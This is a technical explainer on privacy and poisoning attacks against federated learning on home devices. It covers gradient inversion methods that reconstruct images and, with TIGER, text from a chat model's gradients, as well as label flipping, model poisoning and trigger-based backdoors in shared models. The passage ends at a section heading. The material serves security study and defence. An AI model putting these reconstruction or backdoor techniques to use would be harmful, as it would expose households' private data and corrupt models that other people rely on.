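# Gradient leakage and update poisoning in federated learning over home networks

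## How federated learning works on home devices, and who can attack it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. A central server sends out the current model, and each device trains it on its own data and sends back only the resulting change to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is good training material but much of it is too private to copy into a data centre. Within a few years, Google was using the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its QuickType keyboard, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

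Federated learning keeps data on the device, but the update a device sends back depends on that data, and someone who reads the update can sometimes reconstruct the data from it. This attack is called gradient leakage. In another attack, called poisoning, a malicious device sends an update designed to damage the model. The server never sees the data, so it cannot check directly that an update came from honest training. Home networks complicate both attacks because devices drop off the Wi-Fi, finish late or send their updates over a slow uplink, and the server has to build the model from the updates it receives.

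### One round of federated averaging

Most systems use federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues proposed, or a variant of it. The algorithm runs in rounds. As a running example, suppose 1,000 home devices train one model together, and the server invites 50 of them at random in each round. An attacker controls 100 of the devices, and the other 900 are honest.

A model is a long list of numbers called weights, and $w_t$ is the list at the start of round $t$. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's system for Android phones. In that system, a device checks in with the server when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi. The server picks some of the devices that have checked in and tells the rest when to try again. It sends each device it picked $w_t$ and a plan that specifies how to train.

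The device then improves the model on its own examples. A loss function $\ell$ measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla \ell$, has one entry per weight, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose, so a small move against the gradient makes the predictions a little better. The device splits its $n_k$ examples into batches of $B$ examples each, and for every batch $b$ it takes one local step:

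$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step. With $E$ passes over the data, device $k$ takes $E n_k / B$ steps. In one of McMahan and colleagues' experiments, a device with 600 images of handwritten digits made 20 passes in batches of 50, taking 240 steps. A home camera that made one pass over 40 labelled pictures in batches of 10 would take four steps.

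When it has finished, device $k$ holds its own weights $w^k$ and sends the server the weight difference $\Delta_k = w^k - w_t$, along with the count $n_k$. The server waits for a while, then averages what it has. If $R_t$ is the reporting set, meaning the devices whose updates reached the server in round $t$, the new model is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in R_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in R_t} n_j} \, \Delta_k$$

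so a device with twice as many examples has twice the influence. Some versions ignore the counts. Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022), in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, use a plain mean, in which a device with ten examples weighs as much as one with ten thousand.

If a device takes exactly one step, on all its data at once, then $\Delta_k = -\eta g_k$, where $g_k$ is the gradient over its whole dataset. Anyone who knows $\eta$ can then recover the gradient from the update by dividing by $-\eta$. After several steps, $\Delta_k$ is $-\eta$ times a sum of gradients, each computed at slightly different weights, so dividing by $-\eta$ gives only their sum. Designers take several steps to save communication rather than to protect privacy. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than with one step per round.

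Federated averaging relies on every device in a round starting from the same weights, $w_t$. When McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognisers from different random starting weights and averaged them, the resulting model was bad. When both networks started from the same weights, the averaged model had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone.

### Conditions in homes

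Each device has little data. By Bonawitz and colleagues' figures, Google trained its next-word model for Gboard on about 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users, or about 400 sentences per user. The distribution of the data also differs from device to device, which papers call non-IID. A doorbell camera films one street, and a keyboard learns one person's slang. The gradient from one home can therefore point in a quite different direction from the gradient over everybody's data, even when nobody is attacking the system.

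Devices also differ in speed. *Robust Federated Learning Under Real-World Client Churn* (Garg, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 2 to 120 seconds for a device's run time. *Papaya*, a 2021 paper by Huba, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, reports that training times across millions of devices varied by a factor of more than 100. A round that waited for 1,000 devices took 21 times as long as the average device needed.

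Many devices are unavailable at any given time. Garg and colleagues collected production traces in which, on average, between 15% and roughly 50% of devices were available. *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (2026) reports that most smartphones in one trace were both charging and on Wi-Fi less than 40% of the time. These figures are for phones. A mains-powered speaker or thermostat nearly always has power and Wi-Fi, so it should be available more often, though its processor is probably slower.

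Of the devices that do start a round, about one in ten vanishes before the end, and the sources agree on this rather well:

- Bonawitz and colleagues reported 6% to 10% for Google's system in 2019, from computation errors, network failures and phones that stopped being idle or charging.
- Huba and colleagues saw up to 10% at Meta in 2021.
- Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data*, got 11.6%. They simulated training on a one-week trace of 136,000 smartphones, so the comings and goings were real but the rounds were not.

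In Google's logs, 75% of training sessions ended in an accepted upload, 2% broke off midway, and 22% ended with the server rejecting the update as too late. Garg and colleagues cite the 22% as a symptom of unreliable devices, but Google's server probably causes much of it by inviting 130% of the devices it needs and closing the round once enough have reported. A server that invites 130 devices and keeps 100 turns away up to 23% of the devices even on a perfect network.

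With 10% dropout and no surplus invitations, the reporting set in the running example is about 45 devices. When far fewer report, the round is thin, and Google's server abandons a round if the number reporting is below its minimum. Dropout is also uneven across devices. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, more than 30% of devices had never taken part by the time the model converged, and the most active 30% had done 81% of the computing.

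Upload speeds vary just as widely. In 2016, McMahan and colleagues assumed 1 megabyte per second (8 Mbit/s) or less. In Britain, Ookla's *UK Broadband Network Performance Report H1 2026* (2026) reports home uploads of roughly 19 to 70 Mbit/s depending on the provider, against downloads of 68 to 273. ISPreview (2026) gives an average of 5.6 Mbit/s for mobile uploads, based on its users' speed tests. The lowest figure is from Ofcom's *Connected Nations update* (2026), which describes eligible households' right to request a connection with 10 Mbit/s down and 1 Mbit/s up.

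How this affects a round depends on the size of the update. The Gboard model has about 1.4 million weights, or 5.6 megabytes at four bytes each. Huba and colleagues use a 20-megabyte model in one of their benchmarks.

| Uplink | Speed | 5.6 MB update | 20 MB update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal minimum (Ofcom) | 1 Mbit/s | 45 s | 160 s |
| Average mobile (ISPreview) | 5.6 Mbit/s | 8 s | 29 s |
| Slowest home provider (Ookla) | 19 Mbit/s | 2.4 s | 8.4 s |
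| Fastest home provider (Ookla) | 70 Mbit/s | 0.6 s | 2.3 s |

Gboard's rounds took two to three minutes, so on the slowest line, transferring the larger update would take up the whole round and leave no time for training. Real transfers can also take longer than these estimates, which assume a device gets the full speed of the line. *Measuring the Prevalence of WiFi Bottlenecks in Home Access Networks* (2023) compared Wi-Fi and access-line throughput in the same homes at the same time and confirmed that Wi-Fi is a common bottleneck.

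### What bad Wi-Fi looks like to the server

With ordinary protocols, a poor wireless link hardly ever corrupts the updates that the server averages. Wi-Fi hardware resends a frame when no acknowledgement comes back, and TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, resends any packet that still goes missing. The server therefore receives either the complete update, perhaps late, or nothing.

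Ordinary packet loss is small. Gul (2026), in *A Remote WiFi Performance Tool*, left a probe on the shared Wi-Fi of a student building in Liverpool and measured about 0.3% packet loss over ten days. In the same month, an outage beyond the building's router lasted 39 minutes. At Gboard's pace, every device in the building would miss 13 to 19 rounds in a row. The evidence comes from only one building, but the outage looks like a bigger threat to a round than packet loss.

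Crowded Wi-Fi channels delay traffic. In *BLADE*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked 336 million frames of cloud-gaming video through 200 Wi-Fi access points. Delay on the wired part of the path stayed under 200 milliseconds even at the 99.99th percentile, while delay on the whole path, including Wi-Fi, could exceed 1,000 milliseconds. The stall rate rose from 0.08% with two access points nearby to 1.34% with eight or more. A one-second delay disrupts a game but barely affects a model update that already takes eight seconds to upload.

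Only very bad network conditions stop training. In *Surviving the Edge*, Mwanje, Obadofin and colleagues (2026) ran Flower, a widely used federated learning framework, on emulated devices about as powerful as the weakest Raspberry Pi. Packet loss below 30% had no effect. Between 30% and 50%, training time rose by 220% but accuracy fell by only 0.3%. Training failed above 50% loss or with more than five seconds of delay. *FedComm* (2022) found that TCP's communication time rose markedly between 0% and 20% loss, but it measured transfers alone, whereas Mwanje and colleagues timed whole training runs with small updates. *FedComm* also tested UDP, which, unlike TCP, does not resend lost packets. UDP took the same time at every loss rate, but the model's accuracy became erratic on poor links.

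When a strange update arrives over TCP, unusual data, a faulty device or an attacker is a more likely cause than the network.

### Waiting for a round, or updating on arrival

Everything so far assumes synchronous training, in which the server waits for a set of devices and then averages their updates. The slowest device therefore delays the whole set. Inviting extra devices and dropping the slowest ones helps, but it introduces a bias. Huba and colleagues found that slow devices tend to be those with the most data. When the server discarded their updates, perplexity (a measure of error in predicting words, where lower is better) rose by 53% for users at the 99th percentile.

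The alternative is asynchronous training, in which each device uploads its update as soon as it finishes and another device immediately takes its place. In the purest form, the server applies each update as it arrives. Meta's system instead collects updates in a buffer and changes the model each time the buffer holds a set number. No device waits for another, but some updates are stale because their devices started from an older version of the model. If a device downloads version 12 and uploads when the server is at version 15, its update has a staleness of three, and Meta's server adjusts the update's weight based on that number. With many devices training at once, Meta's system reached the target quality about five times faster than synchronous training, with nearly eight times less communication.

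Google chose to train in rounds, partly because secure aggregation needs a fixed group of devices. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. The running example also trains in rounds.

### Four attackers

A *curious server* follows the protocol and cannot change anything, but someone with access to it reads everything that comes in. In the running example, that person sees about 45 separate updates per round, along with the example counts, the model each device started from and the training plan. This is nearly everything needed to attempt reconstruction. Google's system keeps individual updates only in memory, which protects against someone who later searches the logs. Secure aggregation would hide the individual updates altogether.

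A *malicious server* sees the same information and can also send out altered weights, send different weights to different devices, or hand-pick which devices it invites. A device has little means of detecting this because it sees only the model it receives.

*Malicious devices* see less, because each receives the shared model only in the rounds it joins and never sees another device's update. However, the attacker fully controls what they send. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists attackers' options as changing the local loss function, learning rate, number of passes and batch size, replacing the update outright, and coordinating between devices. An attacker can also falsify the example count, because the device reports it and federated averaging does not verify it. If 45 honest devices hold 400 examples each, a single device that claims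 18,000 gets half the weight in the average.

On average, five of the 50 devices that the server invites are malicious, but about one round in 220 has none and about one in 47 has ten or more. A defence that works against 10% malicious devices will therefore sometimes face 20% or more. Google uses Android's attestation feature to check that a genuine phone is running the genuine app. Bonawitz and colleagues claim only that this gives "some protection", and it does not protect against a genuine phone with bad data on it.

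Whether the server can learn from a device's past behaviour depends on how many devices there are. Avent and colleagues describe typical deployments with a million devices or more, where each device will likely take part only once and the server keeps no identifiers. With 1,000 home devices, the server invites each one about once every 20 rounds. If it keeps identifiers, it could build up a record of each device's behaviour, but it could also collect many updates from the same household.

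The last attacker sits *on the network path*, such as in a compromised router, at an internet provider or within radio range of the house. Federated learning traffic is normally encrypted, so this attacker cannot read or usefully alter an update. Severi and colleagues point out that the attacker can still infer which devices take part in each round and drop their traffic. The attacker can also see the shared model by enrolling a device of their own. The server cannot distinguish a device that this attacker has cut off from one with bad Wi-Fi.

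## How private data is reconstructed from an update

When a device has taken only one local training step, the server can calculate the gradient from the device's update. Gradient inversion works backwards from that gradient to the data. With one input and one linear layer, a single division recovers the input. Larger batches and deeper networks make recovery harder, and researchers disagree about how often an attacker could succeed outside the laboratory.

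### One input and one division

A linear layer, also called a fully connected layer, takes a list of numbers $x$, such as pixel brightnesses, and computes $z = Wx + \beta$. Each neuron $j$ in the layer has its own row of weights $W_j$ and its own bias $\beta_j$. Let $\delta_j = \partial \ell / \partial z_j$ be the error at neuron $j$, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that neuron's output rose. Each weight multiplies one entry of the input, while the bias is simply added on, so the chain rule gives

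$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_j} = \delta_j \, x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \beta_j} = \delta_j, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad x = \frac{\partial \ell / \partial W_j}{\partial \ell / \partial \beta_j}.$$

Suppose the input is a two-pixel picture, (0.2, 0.8), and the error at one neuron is 0.5. The weight gradient is then (0.1, 0.4) and the bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (0.2, 0.8), the original picture. The server does not need the learning rate, because it multiplies both gradients and cancels. The division fails only where the error is zero. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces this observation to work from 2017.

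A batch mixes several inputs. Add a second picture, (0.6, 0.4), with an error of 0.3 at the same neuron. The weight gradients add up to (0.28, 0.52) and the bias gradients to 0.8, so the division now returns (0.35, 0.65), which is neither picture. It is a blend of five-eighths of the first and three-eighths of the second. If the second error were −0.3, the result would be (−0.4, 1.4), and no pixel has a negative brightness. For a batch of $B$ inputs,

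$$\frac{\sum_i \delta_{ij} \, x_i}{\sum_i \delta_{ij}} = \sum_i \alpha_{ij} \, x_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_{ij} = 1,$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is the error of input $i$ at neuron $j$. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, derive this form and build an attack on the fact that the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ always sum to one.

Many networks follow a linear layer with a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. When the ReLU outputs zero at a neuron for some input, that input's error there is also zero, so the input adds nothing to the neuron's gradient. If only one picture in a batch of 100 activates a neuron, dividing that neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient still returns that picture exactly.

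### Guessing until the gradients agree

Most image models do not start with a linear layer, so an attacker cannot simply divide. Gradient matching needs only a copy of the model, which the server has. It works as follows:

1. Start from a guess, usually random noise in the shape of the input.
2. Run the guess through the model at the weights $w_t$ and compute its gradient.
3. Measure how far this gradient is from the one the device sent.
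4. Work out how that distance would change if each pixel of the guess changed, and move the pixels a little in the direction that shrinks it.
5. Repeat until the two gradients agree as closely as possible.

Zhu, Liu and Han introduced the attack in 2019. Writing $g$ for the device's gradient and $y$ for the label of the input $x$, they minimised the squared distance

$$\min_{x,\,y} \; \left\| \nabla \ell(w_t; x, y) - g \right\|_2^2.$$

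Their public code targeted small networks with smooth sigmoid activations. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues replaced the distance with one based on the angle between the gradients and added a term for smoothness:

$$\min_{x} \; 1 - \frac{\langle \nabla \ell(w_t; x, y),\, g \rangle}{\| \nabla \ell(w_t; x, y) \| \, \| g \|} + \lambda \, \mathrm{TV}(x).$$

The cosine distance compares only the directions of the gradients, not their magnitudes. Total variation, $\mathrm{TV}(x)$, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Natural images are mostly smooth, so this term steers the search away from noisy images. The label $y$ is usually easy to work out first, provided the batch does not contain several examples of the same class.

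The method is slow. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one attack takes about 10,000 iterations, and about ten times as many when the attacker has to search for good settings. The method also can't guarantee an accurate reconstruction, because very different inputs can produce nearly the same gradient. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a bound on the reconstruction error grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixels. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped objective with a single lowest point, which real networks do not have, but the paper's experiments are consistent with the result. The paper also finds that well-trained models are harder to attack, because different inputs then produce more similar gradients.

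### Recovering whole batches exactly

For networks with linear layers and ReLUs, two properties of the gradient let an attacker separate the training examples blended in it. *SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) was the first attack that let a curious server recover whole batches exactly.

The first property is low rank. Take a layer with 200 neurons and a batch of 20 small colour photographs, each with 3,072 numbers. The weight gradient is a table of 200 rows and 3,072 columns, but it is the product of two much thinner tables:

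$$G = D X^\top,$$

where $D$ (200 by 20) holds the errors and $X^\top$ (20 by 3,072) holds one photograph per row. The rank of $G$, meaning its number of independent rows, is therefore at most 20. The server can read the batch size off the rank, and standard linear algebra splits $G$ into two tables $L$ and $R$ of the same shapes as $D$ and $X^\top$. The rows of $R$ are scrambled mixtures of the photographs. A single 20-by-20 matrix $Q$ unscrambles them:

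$$D = LQ, \qquad X^\top = Q^{-1} R.$$

The second property is sparsity, which lets the server recognise the columns of $Q$. At the start of training, the ReLU sets about half the entries of $D$ to zero. Multiplying $L$ by a correct column of $Q$ produces one column of $D$, so about half the entries in the result are zero. Multiplying by a wrong column produces a mixture of several columns of $D$, which has hardly any zeros.

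SPEAR repeatedly picks $B-1$ rows of $L$ at random and computes a candidate direction orthogonal to all of them. The direction is correct if the ReLU outputs zero for the same photograph at all of those neurons. For a batch of 16, that happens roughly once in 2,000 draws, and finding all 16 columns takes about 180,000 draws. The bias gradient then fixes the scale of each column. Finally, the server checks the recovered photographs by running them through the layer and comparing the neurons they activate with the zeros in $D$.

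On a six-layer network with 200 neurons per layer, Dimitrov and colleagues recovered 99 of 100 batches of 20 images up to rounding error. The result held even for photographs of 720 by 720 pixels, and recovery took under three minutes per batch. Each extra image nearly doubles the number of draws the attack needs. On the same network, the success rate fell to 63% at 24 images.

Bakarsky and colleagues (2025), in *SPEAR++*, removed most of that cost. Instead of drawing rows at random, their attack searches directly for directions $q$ of length one that make the entries of $Lq$ add up, in absolute value, to as little as possible. This favours vectors with many zeros, and mathematicians had already developed fast methods for the problem under the name of dictionary learning. The wider the layer, the larger the batch the attack can handle:

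| Neurons per layer | Images per batch | Batches recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 30 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7% (77% with a different optimiser) |

All these figures are for one gradient step on small photographs. Bakarsky and colleagues' attack also worked on updates from several local steps. With 20 images and 12 steps, they recovered 75% of batches on the 200-neuron network. With 150 images and 75 steps, they recovered 92% on the 4,000-neuron one. They used a much lower image-quality threshold for these results, so the recovered pictures were good likenesses rather than exact copies. The learning rate was 0.01, which may have kept the weights close to $w_t$.

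Both attacks need a linear layer with a ReLU next to it, and a batch smaller than both the number of neurons and the number of entries in each input. Many image networks have such a layer near the end. In these networks, the attack recovers the features that reach the layer, which the attacker must then turn back into a picture. Dimitrov and colleagues tried this with 16 photographs on VGG16, an older image classifier. They recovered the features almost perfectly, but the pictures only approximately.

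### Recovering text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of $d$ numbers, called an embedding, for each one. A transformer, the standard design for language models, multiplies the embeddings $Z$ by several weight matrices, including the query matrix. The gradient of the query matrix is $Z^\top$ times a matrix of errors, so every column of the gradient is a weighted sum of the embeddings in the batch.

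If the batch has fewer tokens than $d$, those blends span only a subspace of the $d$-dimensional space. The true tokens' embeddings lie in this subspace, and any other token's embedding almost certainly lies outside it. DAGER, an earlier attack from 2024, checks each token in the vocabulary and keeps those whose embeddings lie in the subspace. This works well on precise gradients, but a little rounding is enough to put the true tokens farther from the subspace than DAGER's threshold allows.

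Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, use the distance from the slice as a guide instead of a pass-or-fail test. For each position in the text, TIGER starts from 500 random embeddings and adjusts each one to minimise

$$\sum_{l=1}^{15} \left\| \hat z^{\,l} - P^l \hat z^{\,l} \right\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat z^{\,l}$ is the guess as it arrives at layer $l$, scaled to length one, and $P^l$ projects it onto that layer's slice. Chat models read from left to right, so what they compute at one position depends only on the tokens up to that point. TIGER can therefore recover a sentence one token at a time, and it finally replaces each embedding with the closest token in the vocabulary. Models that read the whole text at once, often used for search and classification, force the attack to recover all positions together.

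Kalikman and colleagues tested passages of 16 tokens from Wikipedia on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a Google chat model with about four billion weights. They scored the overlap between recovered and true tokens, with 100 as a perfect match. TIGER scored 98.8 for a single passage and 92.2 for a batch of eight, while DAGER scored 93.7 and 85.8. When they stored the gradients at half the usual precision, TIGER's score on batches of four fell from 99.1 to 94.5, and DAGER's fell to zero. On a smaller model that reads the whole text at once, TIGER scored 90.8 for one passage and 60.3 for sixteen, with many of the tokens out of order.

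The attacker must know how many passages the batch contains and how long each one is. The total number of tokens must also be below $d$, or the slice fills the space and stops excluding anything. Four hundred sentences of ten tokens come to 4,000, which is probably more than $d$ for any language model that a home device could train. A device would therefore be fairly safe from TIGER if it computed one gradient over all its text, but not if it sent the gradient of a few messages.

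### What a malicious server gains

A malicious server, unlike a curious one, can set the weights and biases so that each neuron responds to very few inputs, which makes the simple division work far more often. In one such attack, by Boenisch and colleagues, the server recovered about half of a batch of 100 inputs from a layer with 1,000 neurons. Later attacks adjust the model over several rounds to separate the remaining inputs, and one recovered up to 1,024 photographs from a single batch in ten rounds.

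An attacker who alters the model can also learn which reconstructions are right. This is useful because a wrong row of incomes and ages looks much like a correct one, whereas a blurred face is obviously a failed reconstruction. The attack by Diana and colleagues tests whether it has isolated exactly one record before reading it out, and also recovers the value the model was learning to predict. It needs only the range of each feature, not a sample of similar data. It assumes that the device computes one gradient over all its data and applies whatever weights it receives without checking them.

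An attack that needs ten rounds must get an update from the same device in each one. In the running example, random selection would take about 200 rounds to pick the same device ten times, but a malicious server can invite that device every round.

There is fairly good evidence that devices could detect the older attacks of this kind. Guo and colleagues judge attacks that alter the model to be effective but easy to detect, and they recommend that devices inspect the architecture and weights before training. Valadi and colleagues cite two 2025 reviews, by Du and colleagues and by Carletti and colleagues, as evidence that the manipulation leaves anomalies that devices can detect in the model or gradients. These checks only help devices that run them. In many homes, the company that runs the server also writes the device's software, so a check would mostly protect against a rogue employee or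 an intruder on the server.

### How well the attacks work on realistic models

Several re-evaluations in 2025 and 2026 concluded that early demonstrations had overstated the danger from a curious server. Guo and colleagues compared three families of attack. They considered gradient matching the most practical because it requires only the update. However, its results were poor, and ordinary federated averaging with several local steps already resisted it. Attacks that use an image generator had further requirements, such as a pretrained generator, a set of similar images or a network with sigmoid activations. The third family, which recovers inputs by formula, relied on a malicious server in the versions they reviewed.

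Valadi and colleagues ran the most detailed test on modern image models. They gave the attacker nearly every advantage. In most tests, the device sent the gradient of one image after one step, and the attacker knew the label. The researchers also chose images that were easy to attack. An attack that fails under these conditions should also fail against larger batches.

They also improved the attack by making better use of the statistics from batch normalisation, a layer in many image models that rescales the signals inside the network by their mean and variance. The layer computes these from the current batch in training mode and uses fixed averages stored from earlier in inference mode. Devices often send the stored averages back with the update, and by default each new average is 90% the old one and 10% the current batch's value. The server knows the old average $\mu_{t-1}$, so it can recover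 the batch's mean exactly as $10\mu_t - 9\mu_{t-1}$. Earlier attacks had used the blended average directly.

Even with this advantage, gradient matching failed on most of the models:

| Model and setting | Training mode | Inference mode |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, normalisation before each convolution, 32×32 pixels | Recovered | Not reported |
| ResNet-18, normalisation after each convolution, 32×32 pixels | Failed | Recovered |
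| Swin-T and SwinV2-T, adapted to 32×32 pixels | Recovered | Not reported |
| Swin-T, 224×224 pixels, one image | Partly recovered | Not reported |
| Swin-T, 224×224 pixels, two images | Failed | Not reported |
| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T, MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16, 224×224 pixels | Failed | Not reported |
| YOLOv8-nano (object detector) | Failed | Faintly recovered |
| RetinaNet and DETR (object detectors) | Failed | Failed |

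The two versions of ResNet-18 differ only in the order of operations inside each block. Swin-T, the most vulnerable of the modern classifiers at full resolution, stopped leaking when the batch size increased from one image to two.

To find out why the attacks failed, Valadi and colleagues moved in small steps from random noise to the true image. At each step, they checked whether a move towards the image improved the gradient match more than any of ten random moves of the same size. For the three object detectors in training mode, the best random move gave a closer match at 88% to 97% of the points. An attacker starting from noise would therefore have almost nothing to guide the search towards the image. For YOLOv8-nano in inference mode, no random move gave a closer match, and the attack produced a faint picture. On low-resolution versions of ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, the gradients pointed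 towards the image but the attack still failed, probably because many other images matched the gradient about as well.

The study by Valadi and colleagues has gaps, most of which they acknowledge. They used only one target image per setting and judged success partly by eye. They did not test malicious servers, text, tables of records, or attackers with learned priors, meaning detailed statistical knowledge of what the images look like. An earlier attack, GradViT, took such knowledge from a second, pretrained network and used it to reconstruct 224×224 images from vision transformers, the family that includes ViT-B/16. Valadi and colleagues also warn that small networks working on low-resolution medical images resemble the settings that leaked. The same caution applies to a cheap home camera that trains a small model on thumbnails.

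### Newer attacks on linear layers

The newest attacks appear to contradict these findings. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that starts from the pictures that the simple division recovers, each of which is the only one to activate some neuron. The attack computes what each recovered picture contributed to the gradient and subtracts it. If a neuron was activated by that picture and one other, the division can then recover the other, and the process repeats. Before subtracting a candidate picture's contribution, the attack checks that the picture would have produced the observed bias gradient under one of the possible labels. This check accepts real pictures and rejects blends, so errors do not accumulate.

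With an unaltered model and a width of 1,000 neurons, this attack recovered 94% to 100% of the photographs in ImageNet batches of up to 128. At the same width, SPEAR++ works on batches of about 65. When the server also altered the biases, the attack recovered more than 90% of batches of several hundred on many datasets, in a single round. Studies that found older manipulations easy to detect could not have tested this one, which appeared in September 2026.

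However, the attack targeted a two-layer network that starts with a linear layer, and the device sent the gradient of a single step. For the unaltered case, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi used random starting weights, as in the first round of training. The attack recovered unusual pictures, such as very dark ones, first, and typical ones late or never.

Bouros and Liavas combine gradient matching with the constraint that each blend's weights sum to one. On a three-layer network with batches of 128 small photographs, their reconstructions had a perceptual error of 0.09, against 0.41 for the 2020 version of gradient matching. At 256 photographs, their error rose to 0.33. The network used a variant of the ReLU that keeps every neuron at least slightly active, so the attack does not depend on the zeros that SPEAR needs. With the ordinary ReLU, the attack did much worse than an older method on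 the same photographs at batch sizes of 32 and above, because too few neurons in the second layer were active. Bouros and Liavas tested five batches per setting.

These results don't contradict those of Valadi and colleagues, because the two groups attacked different models. Gradient matching without prior knowledge fails on most modern image networks in ordinary training. Networks that pass raw data directly into a linear layer leak exact copies of it, sometimes from batches of more than 100, and language models can leak short texts. The type of model therefore predicts the risk better than batch size alone. Valadi and colleagues expected no large advance in image attacks without a new channel of leakage, and the newer attacks do not disprove this for convolutional networks and vision transformers.

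### Which home conditions matter

Small batches and single training steps help the attacker most, and both can easily occur in home networks. A device may have only a few new examples since its last round. A server may also cut the number of local steps so that slow devices finish in time, which brings the update closer to a plain gradient. The home camera in the earlier example takes four steps to process 40 pictures in batches of 10. This should hinder gradient matching, but SPEAR++ succeeded after 12 steps.

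Fixed cameras have a further weakness if their model starts with a linear layer. Suppose 40 frames share the same background. The weights of a blend sum to one, so every blend of these frames reproduces the background exactly, even if it scrambles the people walking through it. An attacker who wants to see the inside of a room would not need to separate the frames.

Thermostats and energy meters produce short rows of numbers, which suit a small network of linear layers. SPEAR and SPEAR++ do not apply when the batch has more records than each record has entries, such as a batch of 40 records with 10 entries each. The attack by Diana and colleagues does not have this limit, but it needs a malicious server.

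Freezing the normalisation layers may also raise the risk. Averages computed from only a few pictures are unreliable, so a designer may prefer to use stored averages. This amounts to running the layers in inference mode, the mode in which YOLOv8-nano and one version of ResNet-18 leaked private data.

Dropouts affect which households are most exposed to a server that tries to reconstruct private data. Some attacks combine information from several rounds, so the households whose devices take part most often give the server the most material. If the server sees each update separately, dropouts do not make the remaining updates more revealing.

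Larger batches, more local steps, higher-resolution images, a well-trained model and modern image architectures in training mode all make gradient matching harder. Training the model does not protect linear layers in the same way. When Dimitrov and colleagues attacked a deep layer after 5,000 training steps, their attack succeeded more often and ran much faster than at the start of training. All the results here are for complete updates that the server can read individually. Compression, secure aggregation or added noise would change what the server receives.

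### The Swedish health-care pilot

Two Swedish health-care providers used federated learning in a pilot project to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection reviewed the project in a 2023 report. According to Valadi and colleagues, it concluded that the model weights each provider shared might contain sensitive information. The authority found that an attack would not be easy, but that one provider might still be able to reconstruct the other's private information. The project was not extended, which Valadi and colleagues attribute to this finding.

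Valadi and colleagues present the case as a warning about what happens when nobody can say how likely an attack is. Several of them work at Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that develops federated learning software, so they have an interest in the answer. Their experiments could not have settled the question for the regulator, because they tested only images and the hospitals trained on tables of patient records. The number of participants also mattered, because when two parties average their updates, either one can subtract its own and obtain the other's. A device in a round with 44 others learns only the sum of the others' updates.

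Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning. According to Valadi and colleagues, a 2026 government inquiry treated it as a way to share data responsibly, provided organisations first assess the specific privacy risks.

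## How a malicious device corrupts the shared model

Unlike gradient inversion, which harms the household whose update leaks, poisoning harms every household that uses the model. The damage depends on how far the server lets one update shift the average and how many malicious devices shift it in the same direction.

### What the attacker wants

Suppose the 1,000 devices in the running example are doorbell cameras that learn to label what they see as a person, a parcel, a pet and so on.

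An untargeted attack lowers accuracy on every kind of input. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, consider this a serious threat to commercial systems. If poisoning cuts accuracy from 85% to 80%, every user gets a worse product, and the operator may never notice because nobody knows how accurate the model would have been without the attack.

A targeted attack affects one class or a few chosen inputs. For example, the cameras might label people as pets but get everything else right. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) studied a malicious device that acts alone and tries to make the shared model misclassify chosen inputs with high confidence.

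A backdoor changes the model's behaviour only when a trigger appears. The trigger can be a pattern the attacker adds, such as a sticker, or a feature that occurs naturally, such as a striped background behind a car. For example, a burglar might want cameras to ignore anyone in a certain cap. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures stays normal, so a routine check won't reveal the backdoor. Several malicious devices can also split a trigger, each training on one piece, so that only the complete pattern sets off the backdoor.

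Attackers can pursue any of these goals by tampering with the training data or the update. In data poisoning, the attacker feeds false examples to a device whose training software still works. The simplest method is label flipping. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, the attacker might change every label $l$ to $9 - l$. Raj P V and colleagues describe a more careful version, in which the attacker measures how similarly the model treats the classes and swaps the labels of the closest pair.

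In model poisoning, the attacker breaks into the device and writes the update directly. This is more powerful than data poisoning, which can only produce updates that some set of data would produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this limit with the function $\max(x, y)$. Its gradient with respect to $x$ is always 0 or 1, whatever the data, but an attacker who writes the update can submit a value of one million.

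### Replacing the model with one large update

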